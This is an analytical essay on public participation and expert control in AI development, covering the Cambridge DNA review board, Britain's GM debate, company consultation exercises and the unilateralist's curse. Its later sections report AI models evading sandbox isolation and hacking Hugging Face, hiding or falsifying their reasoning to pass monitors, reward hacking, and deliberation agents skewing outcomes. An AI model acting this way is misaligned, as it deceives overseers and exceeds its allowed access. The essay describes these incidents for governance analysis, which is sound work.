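In 1976, Harvard University planned a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Biologists had debated the dangers at the Asilomar conference the year before and still disagreed. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, warned that a "Frankenstein" might crawl out of the laboratory. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous experiments and set up a review board. It later extended the moratorium by three months.

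In a City of Cambridge (1976) letter, the city manager, James Sullivan, explained how he had chosen the board. He rejected a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, because the two camps would spend their time trying to sway the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of scientists, because scientists were the ones in dispute and few of them lacked a settled view. He appointed residents instead, including a nun, a structural engineer, a former mayor, a public health nurse and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases. Several therefore knew something about health, but none did research in biology. (Accounts differ on whether the board had seven, eight or nine members.)

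The board could hire scientific consultants and ask Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for reports and laboratory plans. Its members met twice a week for four months and heard both sides as a jury would, according to Cambridge Day (2026), a local newspaper. In December they agreed that the research should go ahead under national guidelines and some extra conditions. Matthew Meselson and George Wald, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, both told The Harvard Crimson that the board's work had impressed them.

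The board could only advise, which puts it at L1 and on Arnstein's rung of placation. Its advice became binding when the council made it law in February 1977, by nine votes to none. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required laboratories to train their staff, include a community representative on their safety committees, and try to detect whether experimental organisms had survived in workers' bodies. It banned the most hazardous experiments. Anyone who broke the rules faced a fine of $200 a day, and the city could close the laboratory.

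The council could have ignored the board, but it answered to voters, and Harvard and MIT had to obey the ordinance it passed. An AI company that asks citizens for advice decides for itself whether to follow advice that would restrain it. L1 on the scale can therefore include both citizens who may end up writing the law by advising an elected council and citizens who depend on a company's goodwill.

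Michael John Gorman, the director of the MIT Museum, recommends the Cambridge board as a model for AI. In MIT News, he calls it "a third path" between reckless acceleration and fearful prohibition. The city's oversight committee still exists, and 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits there, so public control did not drive the industry away.

It is harder to say how much the board improved safety. Time's *Doomsday* described the city's standards as only slightly stricter than the national ones. Recombinant DNA has led to no public health crisis in Cambridge or anywhere else, including places that never had such a board. The board also dealt with laboratories at known addresses, which an inspector could visit. Even so, one councillor, Barbara Ackerman, said that the city could not stop the research, because scientists would do it "in their basements in Belmont", a neighbouring town (Dalton,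 in *City Council Approves DNA Research*). A city that tried to regulate a chatbot would face activity outside its jurisdiction from the start.

### "GM Nation?"

Citizens in Cambridge who looked into a new technology ended up allowing it, but citizens in Britain in 2003 did not. The British government was deciding whether to let farmers grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially, and sponsored a national debate called "GM Nation?". According to *On evaluating the GM Nation?* (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006), the government promised to consider ordinary people's views alongside those of its expert advisers.

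A board independent of the government ran the debate. Hansard (2003), the record of Parliament, describes a launch on 3 June and six regional events, followed by local meetings that anyone could organise. People could also take part through a website. In six weeks there were 675 public meetings, and the organisers received about 37,000 feedback forms.

Because anyone could attend a meeting or return a form, the organisers also set up ten "narrow-but-deep" discussion groups. The Open University explains that these excluded people who already knew a lot about GM or were involved in the controversy. Each group met at the beginning and end of the debate, so the organisers could compare its members with people who had chosen to come to the open meetings.

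The official report found little support for growing GM crops soon. Participants wanted a delay, so that further research could remove the risks or reduce them to an acceptable level. It also said that people's attitudes hardened as they engaged more with the subject. These participants went to meetings and became more worried, which is a reason to doubt that the public will accept AI once it understands it.

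But critics disputed whether the participants represented the country. McCarthy (2003), in *GM crops?*, took the result as proof of deep hostility "across the population". In *Conduct of the GM public debate* (TSO, 2003), however, a committee of MPs called the debate "an opportunity missed", because it had mostly reached self-selected people who already held views. The MPs blamed the government for providing too little money and far too little time. The economic and scientific reviews meant to inform the debate had also come out too late.

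A survey taken just after the debate supports the MPs. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that 36% of a representative sample of 1,363 people opposed GM food, which is less than a majority, while 13% supported it and 39% did neither. Many people saw both sides, since 85% thought too little was known about the long-term health effects, but 56% agreed that GM crops could benefit developing countries.

The 37,000 forms came only from people who chose to send one in, so the much smaller survey is a better guide to what the British thought. But its respondents had not spent an evening discussing the evidence, so it cannot show what they would have thought if they had. The ten small groups came closest to testing that, but they were too few to represent the country.

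"GM Nation?" was a consultation, at L1, and nobody had to act on the result. Just Food reported that many participants suspected the government had already made up its mind, although the minister, Margaret Beckett, said she would not ignore them. In March 2004 she approved one GM maize in principle, with conditions, and opposed growing the GM beet and oilseed rape tested in field trials, because the trials had shown harm to wildlife. The maize's developer withdrew it within weeks. The government might have reached the same decision without the debate, since the field trials alone could justify it.

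### What AI companies did with the answers

The best-known exercise by an AI company is Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI. In 2023 about 1,000 Americans, chosen to be roughly representative, proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals online. Anthropic removed duplicates, reworded the principles and trained an experimental model on them. About half of their content overlapped with the principles Anthropic had written itself. The experimental model was about as capable as a model trained on Anthropic's own principles and showed less social bias in tests.

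Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic later used one clause from the exercise to train a model it released. They say the exercise "arguably" counts as L1, and would have reached L2 if Anthropic had decided in advance how it would edit the public's principles and on what grounds it could reject them. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution for its models, which its staff wrote with comments from outside experts.

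In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each through its "democratic inputs" grants to test methods of public deliberation, then set up its own team to continue the work. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge sample answers, compared their judgments with its Model Spec, and changed some of the rules where the two disagreed. OpenAI decided which changes to make, so this was L1 too.

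Meta's Community Forums come closest to a mini-public, a group of citizens who hear evidence, deliberate and report. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab helped Meta run one on generative AI in 2023, with about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They met in small groups by video, questioned experts and answered the same survey before and after. Meta later held a forum on AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Ovadya and colleagues place these forums at L1 as well, because they inform Meta's decisions but do not bind the company.

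In all three cases, the company chose the question and could reject the answer. The companies asked the public how a chatbot should behave, but none asked whether to release one. The exercises therefore gave people a say in design but no power over the decision to impose a risk.

Public authorities have also begun to consult residents about AI or to use AI to consult them. In 2025, the government of Washington, D.C. used the online platform Deliberation.io to help people discuss public questions, and Cambridge held a town hall meeting on a future shaped by AI. Such discussions have no legal effect by themselves, but a city council can give them legal effect, as Cambridge's did in 1977.

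### Participation-washing

Mushkani and colleagues describe the charge of "participation-washing", which applies when an organisation invites people to take part but gives them no real power and does not follow up on what they say. The organisation gains the appearance of public approval, and the participants have given up their time for nothing.

*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compared what official guidance recommends with what companies do. The researchers read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations outside the private sector, such as the OECD and Amnesty International. Twenty-six of these organisations recommended involving outsiders to share out decision-making power. The researchers then surveyed 130 people who develop AI, most of whom answered about one particular system, and interviewed ten of them.

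The developers did involve outsiders, but mainly customers:

| Group | Developers who said their system affected it | Developers who involved it |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 28% | 4% |
| People affected without using the system | 32% | 11% |

By comparison, 58% involved typical users. Developers were not significantly more likely to involve non-users or the public when they expected the system to affect those groups. Only 11% said they involved people to give those affected some control. The most common methods were testing prototypes and testing ease of use, which happen after someone has decided what the product is for. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's purpose with the people it would affect.

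One interviewee had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, but the managers responded only to the danger of bad press. The sample came from an online research panel and the researchers' own networks, so the exact percentages may not hold for the industry. But even these interviewees, who were unusually sympathetic to participation, described it this way.

Most of this is closer to market research than to participation-washing, since a company can test whether its buttons are easy to find without claiming a public mandate. The charge of participation-washing fits better when a company presents the public's advice as democratic control.

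Non-binding advice can still improve decisions. People outside a company may notice a danger that its engineers have missed, and the Cambridge board showed that residents without research experience could understand a technical dispute well enough to impress scientists on both sides. Anthropic's experimental model became less biased even though nobody was bound to use the public's principles. Ovadya and colleagues add that organisations need practice, and that taking on too much at once can backfire.

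Both points can be true of the same exercise. If a thousand people persuade a company to make its chatbot fairer, the chatbot's users benefit, but the company has no more right than before to expose anyone to the chatbot's risks. A company can answer the charge most convincingly by stating beforehand what it will do with the result, then publishing what it rejected and why.

### Losing a vote

Even a fair process leaves some people on the losing side. Political scientists call their willingness to accept the decision as legitimate "losers' consent." In Cambridge, Vellucci proposed a complete ban on the research and lost. He then voted for the ordinance with everyone else, but filed an affidavit recording his opposition.

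In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested whether hearing from other people makes losing a vote easier to accept. They recruited 181 Americans online to vote on three proposals about work, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour, and fixed the results so that every participant lost all three votes. About half the participants first explored a display that showed where others stood and let them listen to recordings of the experiences behind those views. Some had also spent 45 minutes telling an AI interviewer about their own lives and opinions.

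People who saw the display trusted the decisions more (by 0.71 standard deviations) and felt they understood them better (by 0.77). They were also more willing to comply (by 0.34), but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06). Their opinions on the proposals hardly changed, so people can come to trust a decision without agreeing with it, which is what losers' consent requires.

The interview made people feel more heard, but the display raised trust much less among those who had been interviewed. This comparison is weaker, because the researchers recruited the people without interviews separately. Fulay and colleagues suspect that the interviewees had invested more in the process and so took defeat harder. Inviting people to speak may raise their expectations, and a company that then ignores them could end up less trusted than if it had never asked.

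The experiment's method also shows how someone could misuse the finding. To make the results believable, the researchers chose who appeared in the display, so that the crowd seemed to favour the side that won. The participants' votes had no effect, yet their trust rose. A company could use a similar display to win trust for a decision it had already made, and a survey of participants would not reveal that their votes hadn't counted.

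### Can a few hundred people speak for millions?

A deliberating group is kept small so that everyone in it can question the same expert and discuss the answer. Even so, if organisers chose 300 people purely at random, the group's initial split on a yes-or-no question would usually fall within six percentage points of the whole population's. More than a hundred times as many people took part in "GM Nation?", but they represented the public less well.

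But the group's views change once it has heard the evidence, as they are meant to. The political philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that citizens who did not take part have no particular reason to think they would have reached the same conclusion, so following the group means deferring to it blindly. People do defer to juries and parliaments, but a jury applies laws made by others, and voters can remove a parliament, which they cannot do to a group of 300 people that has already disbanded.

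The most successful mini-publics have left the final decision to voters or elected officials. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that the country liberalise its abortion law. The change required a referendum, and about two-thirds of voters approved it the following year. Citizens outside the assembly did not have to accept its authority, because they could weigh its reasons and vote for themselves. Stockholm's residents also voted for themselves, after a trial of the congestion charge. In Cambridge, the elected council made the final decision.

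People who didn't take part also have to know that the exercise took place. Ovadya and colleagues treat public awareness and trust in the process as conditions for giving it more power. By March 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all consulted the public, but hardly any Americans in Quinnipiac's poll that month felt represented by the people leading AI development. This suggests that consulting a thousand people has done little to convince the other 300 million or so, though it doesn't show that the exercises failed at what they were designed to do.

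In Fulay and colleagues' experiment, the display raised trust most among people who had not given an interview themselves. They are the nearest equivalent to the absent public, although they did cast a vote. The result gives a modest reason to hope that outsiders will trust a mini-public more if they can hear its members explain their reasons. Recordings can reach far more people than could attend a meeting.

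### Sending an AI agent instead

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, propose a way to include many more people. An AI agent interviews each person and then argues for her views in a discussion with other people's agents, while another AI drafts a policy and revises it after each round. The researchers, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, an AI developer, tested this with 746 Americans. Each person helped to divide a budget between four AI safety priorities in three different ways:

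| Process | Average satisfaction, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The person joined the discussion herself | 7.6 |
| An agent represented her | 6.9 |
| A single AI interviewed her and wrote the policy | 6.1 |

The agents therefore did better than a single AI, and people rated them almost as fair as taking part in person. Anthis and colleagues say the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and taking part directly, which fits their longer questionnaire. On the simple ratings in the table, the agents closed about half the gap (0.8 of 1.5 points).

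Those who took part "directly" in the experiment discussed the budget with four AI agents playing invented people, and no participant talked to another human. When asked to compare being represented by an agent with a discussion among humans, participants were evenly split, but they had experienced only the first.

Agents can also distort the result. In 5,947 simulated discussions, an agent gained influence for its owner by writing more, cooperating less, stating its preferences in numbers and speaking later. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 moved the outcome further towards their owners' wishes than agents running on four other models did. If people had to bring their own agents, people with better software or more aggressive instructions would have more influence. In the human study, 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation. A fixed limit on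 how much each agent may say could help, but nobody has tested this.

Another drawback is that people who send an agent learn less from the discussion. Participants changed their own budgets by 15.4 percentage points on average when they took part themselves and by 13.9 when an agent spoke for them. The difference is small, but an agent can only defend the views its owner held during the interview, whereas a member of the Cambridge board could change her mind in the third month of hearings.

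Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human participation without replacing it. A city could use them to collect detailed opinions from 100,000 residents before a smaller group deliberates in person. The researchers also see a use for agents in discussions that depend on confidential company information. Agents would be most useful to a developer in these discussions, but citizens would also find them hardest to check there. If a person's agent approves a model's release based on test results she is not allowed to read, she cannot tell whether it represented her well, and she has not knowingly accepted the risk.

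## Is development by a few experts safer?

Step 2 of the argument for wide release is that people can encounter AI while the stakes are low. Defenders of centralised expert development reply that a few specialists would make fewer mistakes, or would at least keep them inside a laboratory. The two sides disagree about which arrangement would cause less harm, regardless of what the public thinks of it. Events in 2026 cast some doubt on both sides' predictions.

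### What developers learn from release

A company's testers can try only a tiny part of what its users will do. If a fault appears at random once in 10,000 sessions, a team that runs 2,000 test sessions has an 82% chance (0.9999²⁰⁰⁰) of missing it. A million people who each use the model three times a day will encounter it about 300 times on the first day. In April 2025, for example, ChatGPT's users noticed that an update had made the model flatter them, which OpenAI's tests had missed.

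Release also improves defences. OpenAI protects its models with several layers of safeguards, so that harm occurs only if every layer fails. When someone gets past a layer, the company can fix it before the next model comes out. Others adapt too. After a few crude scams with cloned voices, a bank can stop accepting a voice as proof of identity before more convincing ones arrive.

Finally, if a developer takes ten small steps instead of one large one, no single launch has to be right the first time.

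Withholding a model may also delay the risks only briefly. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI said it expected many other models, including open-source ones, to match its most capable hacking systems soon. A hospital would then face criminals with such tools even if OpenAI withheld its own, and it would be better off if its security staff had already practised with them. This is a good reason to give defenders early access, but a weaker reason to give everybody access at once.

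### What release cannot undo

The case for release assumes that the first mistakes are small and that somebody can correct them, but misuse can cause serious harm that nobody can undo. A public release gives the same model to a hospital's security staff and to criminals who want to attack the hospital. The criminals need only one serious weakness, so the staff have to find and repair all of them without closing the wards. The developer may learn a lot from a successful attack, but only after patients have been harmed.

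A company also cannot withdraw a model once it has published the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, for anyone to download. OpenAI accepts that before release, a developer should consider how a malicious person could modify the model, for example by training it further. Further training can remove the model's refusals of harmful requests, and the developer cannot monitor what the modified copy does.

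Commercial competition makes the release of AI less gradual. Each successful product shows rivals what is possible and earns money for the next model, and a company that spends six extra months testing may lose its customers to one that doesn't. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry shares safety standards. His warning suggests that the labs were not leaving enough time to learn from one release before making the next.

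### Lessons from weak systems

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, doubts that even a slow series of releases would help much. Altman showed him a draft of *Planning for AGI and beyond* before publishing it in 2023, and Soares later published his comments. He did not think deploying weaker systems first would help with the problems he believed humanity would have only one chance to solve. He expected AI's abilities to change sharply, however gradually companies had released earlier products.

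Deception is one example of why such a change would matter. Overseers catch a weak model that tries to mislead them, so they learn how to catch weak models. If a later model is good enough to mislead them, it passes the old checks, and the overseers discover the problem only when the model does something harmful.

The disagreement between Soares and OpenAI depends mainly on whether AI capabilities will increase sharply. OpenAI expects progress to be continuous, and Soares did not argue for the sharp change in his comments. If each system is only a little more capable than the last, a check that works today will probably work on the next model or fail in a way that people survive. But if one system is far more capable than those before it, a perfect record with the earlier systems is little evidence that the check will work on the new one.

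Reports from inside the companies give Soares some support. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Researchers have long monitored models by having them write out their reasoning. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide this reasoning or give a false account that passes monitoring. The sources are anonymous and outsiders cannot check the models, but if the sources are right, a safeguard that worked on weaker systems is failing on stronger ones. In August, OpenAI had said it would use much more computing power to monitor this kind of reasoning.

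There is also evidence that weak systems give warning of problems in stronger ones. OpenAI traces its July incident partly to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developer did not intend. Researchers saw this about a decade ago in a boat-racing game, where the AI kept collecting the same targets and never finished the race. They knew of the fault long before it became dangerous but did not learn how to prevent it. OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive for future systems".

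Soares preferred to learn by studying how models work internally, which doesn't require releasing them to the public. He thought that if progress stopped, researchers would have years of useful safety work to do on existing systems. He wanted everyone to share the benefits of AGI, but thought giving everyone early access would be like "a nuclear bomb in every household", because he expected the first AGI systems to let their owners overpower everyone else.

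He was willing for people to build defensive technology behind closed doors, preferably under a government. But he also said that people who build powerful technology and think they aren't endangering the world are often wrong. This concern applies to a closed group of experts as much as to a company selling a product.

### The unilateralist's curse

The number of developers matters even if all of them are careful. Suppose ten developers have each built a model that is too dangerous to release, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe and releasing it. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one releases a dangerous model.

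Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. If N people can each act alone, and each has a probability p of wrongly thinking the action good, the chance that somebody acts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

When any developer can release a system alone, the most optimistic one decides for everyone, and in a larger group that developer is more likely to be badly mistaken. If each developer has an independent 5% chance of error per decision and the same choice comes up five times, ten developers have a 92% chance of making at least one dangerous release, compared with 23% for a single developer.

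Bostrom and his co-authors give the example of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, perhaps four governments knew how it worked, and all of them kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought this secrecy let a small elite decide nuclear policy without public scrutiny. Their reason was much like the democratic argument for releasing AI, and the governments' secrecy did not prevent them from acting on it.

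The 40% figure assumes that all ten developers have equally dangerous models, that each can release its model without anyone else's permission, and that they care only about the common good. Real companies earn money from a release, which gives them a reason to judge the model safe and could push the error rate above 5%.

A 40% chance of a dangerous release also requires the ten developers to make their mistakes independently, which is doubtful, because AI companies use similar training methods and tests and hire from the same small group of researchers. If all ten rely on one test and always reach the same judgment, the chance is 5%, the same as for one developer. If they judge identically in half of cases and independently in the other half, the chance is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 40%, or about 23%.

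Correlation therefore weakens the curse, but it also makes the alternatives less useful:

| Who can allow the release | Chance of a dangerous release, independent errors | Chance if everyone judges identically |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of ten developers | 40% | 5% |
| A single project | 5% | 5% |
| At least six of the ten, by vote | 0.0003% | 5% |
| Any one of ten developers, with a regulator's approval | 2% | 5% |

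(The last row gives the regulator the same 5% error rate and has it make one judgement about the danger that all ten models share.)

If developers' judgements are independent, one project is much safer than ten developers acting alone, but a vote or a competent regulator is safer still. If their judgements are identical, one project is no safer than ten. The unilateralist's curse is therefore an argument for deciding jointly about dangerous releases, which developers can do without merging. Bostrom and his co-authors point out that letting the tallest person decide would also lift the curse, so the gain comes from making a single decision and not from expertise.

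In 1974, a large group of American biologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA experiments until they could discuss the dangers together. The moratorium held until they met at the Asilomar conference the following year. They were able to make this joint decision without moving into one laboratory.

A developer can also correct for the curse on its own, by asking what it should believe if it were the only one of ten developers that thought the release was safe. In one version of the model by Bostrom and colleagues, a person who is the only one able to act should do so whenever the benefit looks positive. When four people can act, each should do so only if the benefit looks at least as large as the typical error in estimating it.

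The curse also works in reverse, when any member of a group can block something good. Suppose ten governments ran an international AI project and each had a veto. If each independently had a 5% chance of wrongly blocking a valuable medical model, the chance of losing it would be about 40%. Even if requiring everyone's consent makes a project safe, it may still do harm by withholding treatments.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support the warning, because much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most officials with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and his co-authors partly concede the point, but reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies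 may have been so deferential that they benefited from a bias towards acting alone. I think the objection is right about leaks and unpopular ideas, where one success can outweigh many embarrassing mistakes. It is much less convincing about a model that could cause a catastrophe, because a society might not survive to benefit from later successes.

### Proposals for a single project

Some people would go further than joint decisions and have one organisation build the most powerful systems. In the national version, the United States would merge its leading efforts under government control. Both supporters and critics compare this with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* objects to comparing today's AI industry with the Manhattan Project, because the American government started and oversaw that project and understood the science. Gibbons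 (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

In October 2026 President Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". Il Giornale's *Trump, mossa strategica* compares the move to the Manhattan Project because it concentrates responsibility in the executive and leaves Congress out for now. But companies still build the models, so the move centralises policy more than development.

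The international version would bring several governments into one project. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, has compared projects led by the United Nations, a single government, private companies and a coalition of countries. Its paper *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively favours an international project, and includes a draft treaty in plain English so that readers have a concrete proposal to criticise. In a podcast on this work, Forethought describes an "Intelsat model", named after the international body that ran communications satellites. AGI would be commercial infrastructure rather than a weapon or a science project, and countries would join a coalition led by the United States under agreed voting rules.

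A single project of either kind could slow down without worrying about its members' rivals, share what its researchers learn about safety, and make one decision about each release. It would also hold extraordinary power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI would in effect become the government of the world if AI improves fast enough.

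### Would one Western project be safer?

Davidson and Hadshar examine the national version of this question most thoroughly in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They compare one Western project with several in terms of competition, security and power.

A merger would remove the competition that gives Western companies a reason to neglect safety. The gain may be smaller than it looks, because teams inside the merged project could still compete, and governments could instead regulate separate companies. A merger would also lose some benefits of competition. Companies look for faults in each other's systems, and some publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

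The effect on the United States' lead over China is harder to predict. Pooling all the West's computer chips might lengthen that lead, which the United States could use to pause at a dangerous moment. If it were two years ahead, for instance, it could spend a year on safety tests and still finish first. But China might merge its own projects in response, and the American project might get slower and less inventive as it became more bureaucratic. A government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China would also find it politically difficult to pause.

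InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) describes a paper by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Pachocki and others on what might happen if AI takes over AI research. They warn that a small lead could become a decisive advantage for one company or state, and that even the prospect of this could provoke an international conflict.

A single project would have fewer systems for thieves to attack, and the government could help guard them. But the project would also be a more valuable target, and one theft could expose everything the West had. If the project grew very large, it might have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller companies together. Davidson and Hadshar think a merger would make a model's weights harder to steal, but would also make China try harder to steal them. They therefore expect a merger to do more to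 keep models from small groups than from China.

Their deciding concern is power. If the project had no rivals, fewer outsiders would have both the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing. Its leaders could keep the best systems for themselves, because no competitor would force them to sell. Someone could more easily train a model to be secretly loyal to one person, and a small group might use it to seize control of the country. The designers could try to prevent this by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, or by limiting the project's legal powers. But a government can reverse a policy more easily than it can abolish competition among independent companies, so these protections might disappear just when the project became powerful enough to make them necessary.

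They think a merger would probably do more harm than good, but they call the answer very unclear. They put the chance of disaster from AI that pursues the wrong goals below 10%, which is lower than many researchers' estimates. Someone who thinks AI is much more likely to escape human control could accept their reasoning and still prefer one project. Critics of their analysis point out that each additional project adds another chance of building an AI that escapes control. They also assumed that governments could fairly easily regulate competition between Western companies, but Pachocki's warning two years later suggests that nobody had yet done so.

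They think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects, and they suggest two designs between the extremes. A central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models nearly as good as its best with private companies. Or separate companies could keep developing AI but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. The second design resembles the last row of the table above, except that companies need approval before training, not just before release.

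Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 473* that RAND, an American policy research institute, also advised the United States to keep its options open because so much about the next stage of AI is unknown. RAND recommended spending now on tools to inspect AI systems at home and abroad, ways to verify international agreements, and plans for emergencies.

### Harm without release

In July 2026, OpenAI's models did serious harm before OpenAI had released the main one responsible, although all these arguments treat release as the moment when danger begins. According to OpenAI, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them during internal tests of their hacking skills, then broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release and that nobody had told to attack another company.

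OpenAI tested the model with weaker safeguards than the public gets, to find out what the model could do. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the safeguards on its products would have identified the behaviour as unsafe. In this respect, the model was more dangerous when experts were testing it than it would have been as a product.

The incident shows that withholding a model protects people from misuse but not from the model itself. It doesn't show that releasing the model would have been safer, because criminals could then have told it to attack hospitals, and some would have looked for ways around the safeguards. Developers who withhold a dangerous system still have to test it somewhere, so the safety of expert development depends on how well they contain the tests.

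OpenAI did not contain these tests well. One of its teams saw similar behaviour in late May, while the company was training new models, but the people handling a related security problem in July did not grasp its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm. OpenAI invited two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, but asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

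Experts in the same organization can overlook what a colleague has already seen, and a merged national project would be larger and more secretive than OpenAI. But it might have better security, so one company's failure is limited evidence about how such a project would perform.

OpenAI promised stronger isolation in August. unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) reports that an internal research model later broke through its network isolation again, and that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In a statement on 18 November, the company said it now requires training environments for frontier models to be cut off from the internet, and assesses safety at several stages of development.

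Mills reports that by late November, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to stop releasing their strongest models and use them only internally. Companies could then sell access for particular kinds of work, such as science and mathematics. This would resemble centralised expert development, except that the companies would have chosen it and no government would be in charge. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company's responsibility begins in training.

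Some of the employees wanted to stop training new models. Neither gradual release nor a single expert project requires that. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a member of Congress, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Hinton, Pachocki and their co-authors proposed something less drastic in October. According to InfoCom, they want auditors inside the leading companies, limits on how quickly AI's abilities may grow, and supervisors with the power to stop high-stakes experiments. A rule covering only releases would not have applied to the tests in July. A supervisor could have intervened in May, when the first signs appeared during training runs, if the team that saw them had reported them.

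## Is development by a few experts more accountable?

OpenAI told the public a lot about how its AI agents broke into Hugging Face. But the company chose the outside investigators and the period they examined, and they could not penalise it for what they found. Whether this made OpenAI accountable depends on whether disclosure is enough, or whether outsiders must also be able to set the terms of the investigation and impose penalties.

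In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as an official or an organisation, and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor is accountable if it must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrow enough to check whether an actor meets it. Bovens was writing about the European Union, but the definition fits a company just as well.

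Consequences other than fines can be enough, including bad publicity. Many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone, but an official who ignores one may have to answer to a minister or to parliament. If nothing can happen to the actor, Bovens thinks the actor is only providing information.

On this definition, neither transparency nor participation amounts to accountability. A company can publish a report without having to answer questions about it. A citizens' panel that helps write a chatbot's rules influences the company beforehand, but to hold it to account, the panel would need the power to ask later why the chatbot broke those rules and to impose consequences if the answer was bad.

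### The case for experts

Defenders of centralised expert development can use this definition to argue against wide release. When a model with millions of users does harm, the developer can blame the user, and the user can blame the company that built a product on the model. A few licensed specialists are easy to identify, have written duties and can lose their careers. If a regulator supervises them, the regulator answers to a minister, who answers to parliament, which answers to the voters, including those who never use AI.

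Citizens chosen by lot compare badly in this respect, because nobody can dismiss them once their group has disbanded.

Accountability depends more on whom the experts must answer to than on how few they are. A secret government project might have only five decision-makers and nobody outside it who knows enough to question them.

Accountability mostly concerns what someone has already done, which is a problem if the harm could be catastrophic. Bovens notes that it also works in advance, because people who expect to be questioned take more care. But a company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, so the threat of a penalty may not make it careful enough. This is a good reason to make developers justify a product before they release it, as makers of medicines must.

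### Why people accept medicines they never voted on

In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new drug first tests it in the laboratory and on animals. It usually tries the drug next on a few dozen volunteers, then on hundreds of patients, and finally on hundreds or thousands more, often comparing it with a placebo or an existing treatment. An ethics committee reviews the trials, and the participants give informed consent. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines the results and decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks for a particular condition. After approval, doctors and patients report side effects, and the agency can add warnings or withdraw its approval.

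Patients do not vote on which drugs are approved, but their representatives in Congress wrote the rules. In 1938, Congress required companies to show that drugs were safe, after a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide had killed more than 100 people. In 1962, it also required proof that drugs work, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly abroad. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking its manufacturer for better evidence.

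When experts seem to get a decision wrong, the system also has ways to respond that don't rely on their agency to correct itself. In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, against the advice of its outside advisers. Three of them resigned, two congressional committees investigated, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, severely restricted payment for the drug. The manufacturer gave up the drug in 2024.

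A general-purpose chatbot lacks much of what makes this system acceptable:

| | A medicine | A general-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| What experts judge | One product for stated conditions | A system that people use for almost anything |
| Evidence | Trials with a comparison group | Tests on a sample of possible tasks |
| After approval | The drug stays the same | The company can change the model |
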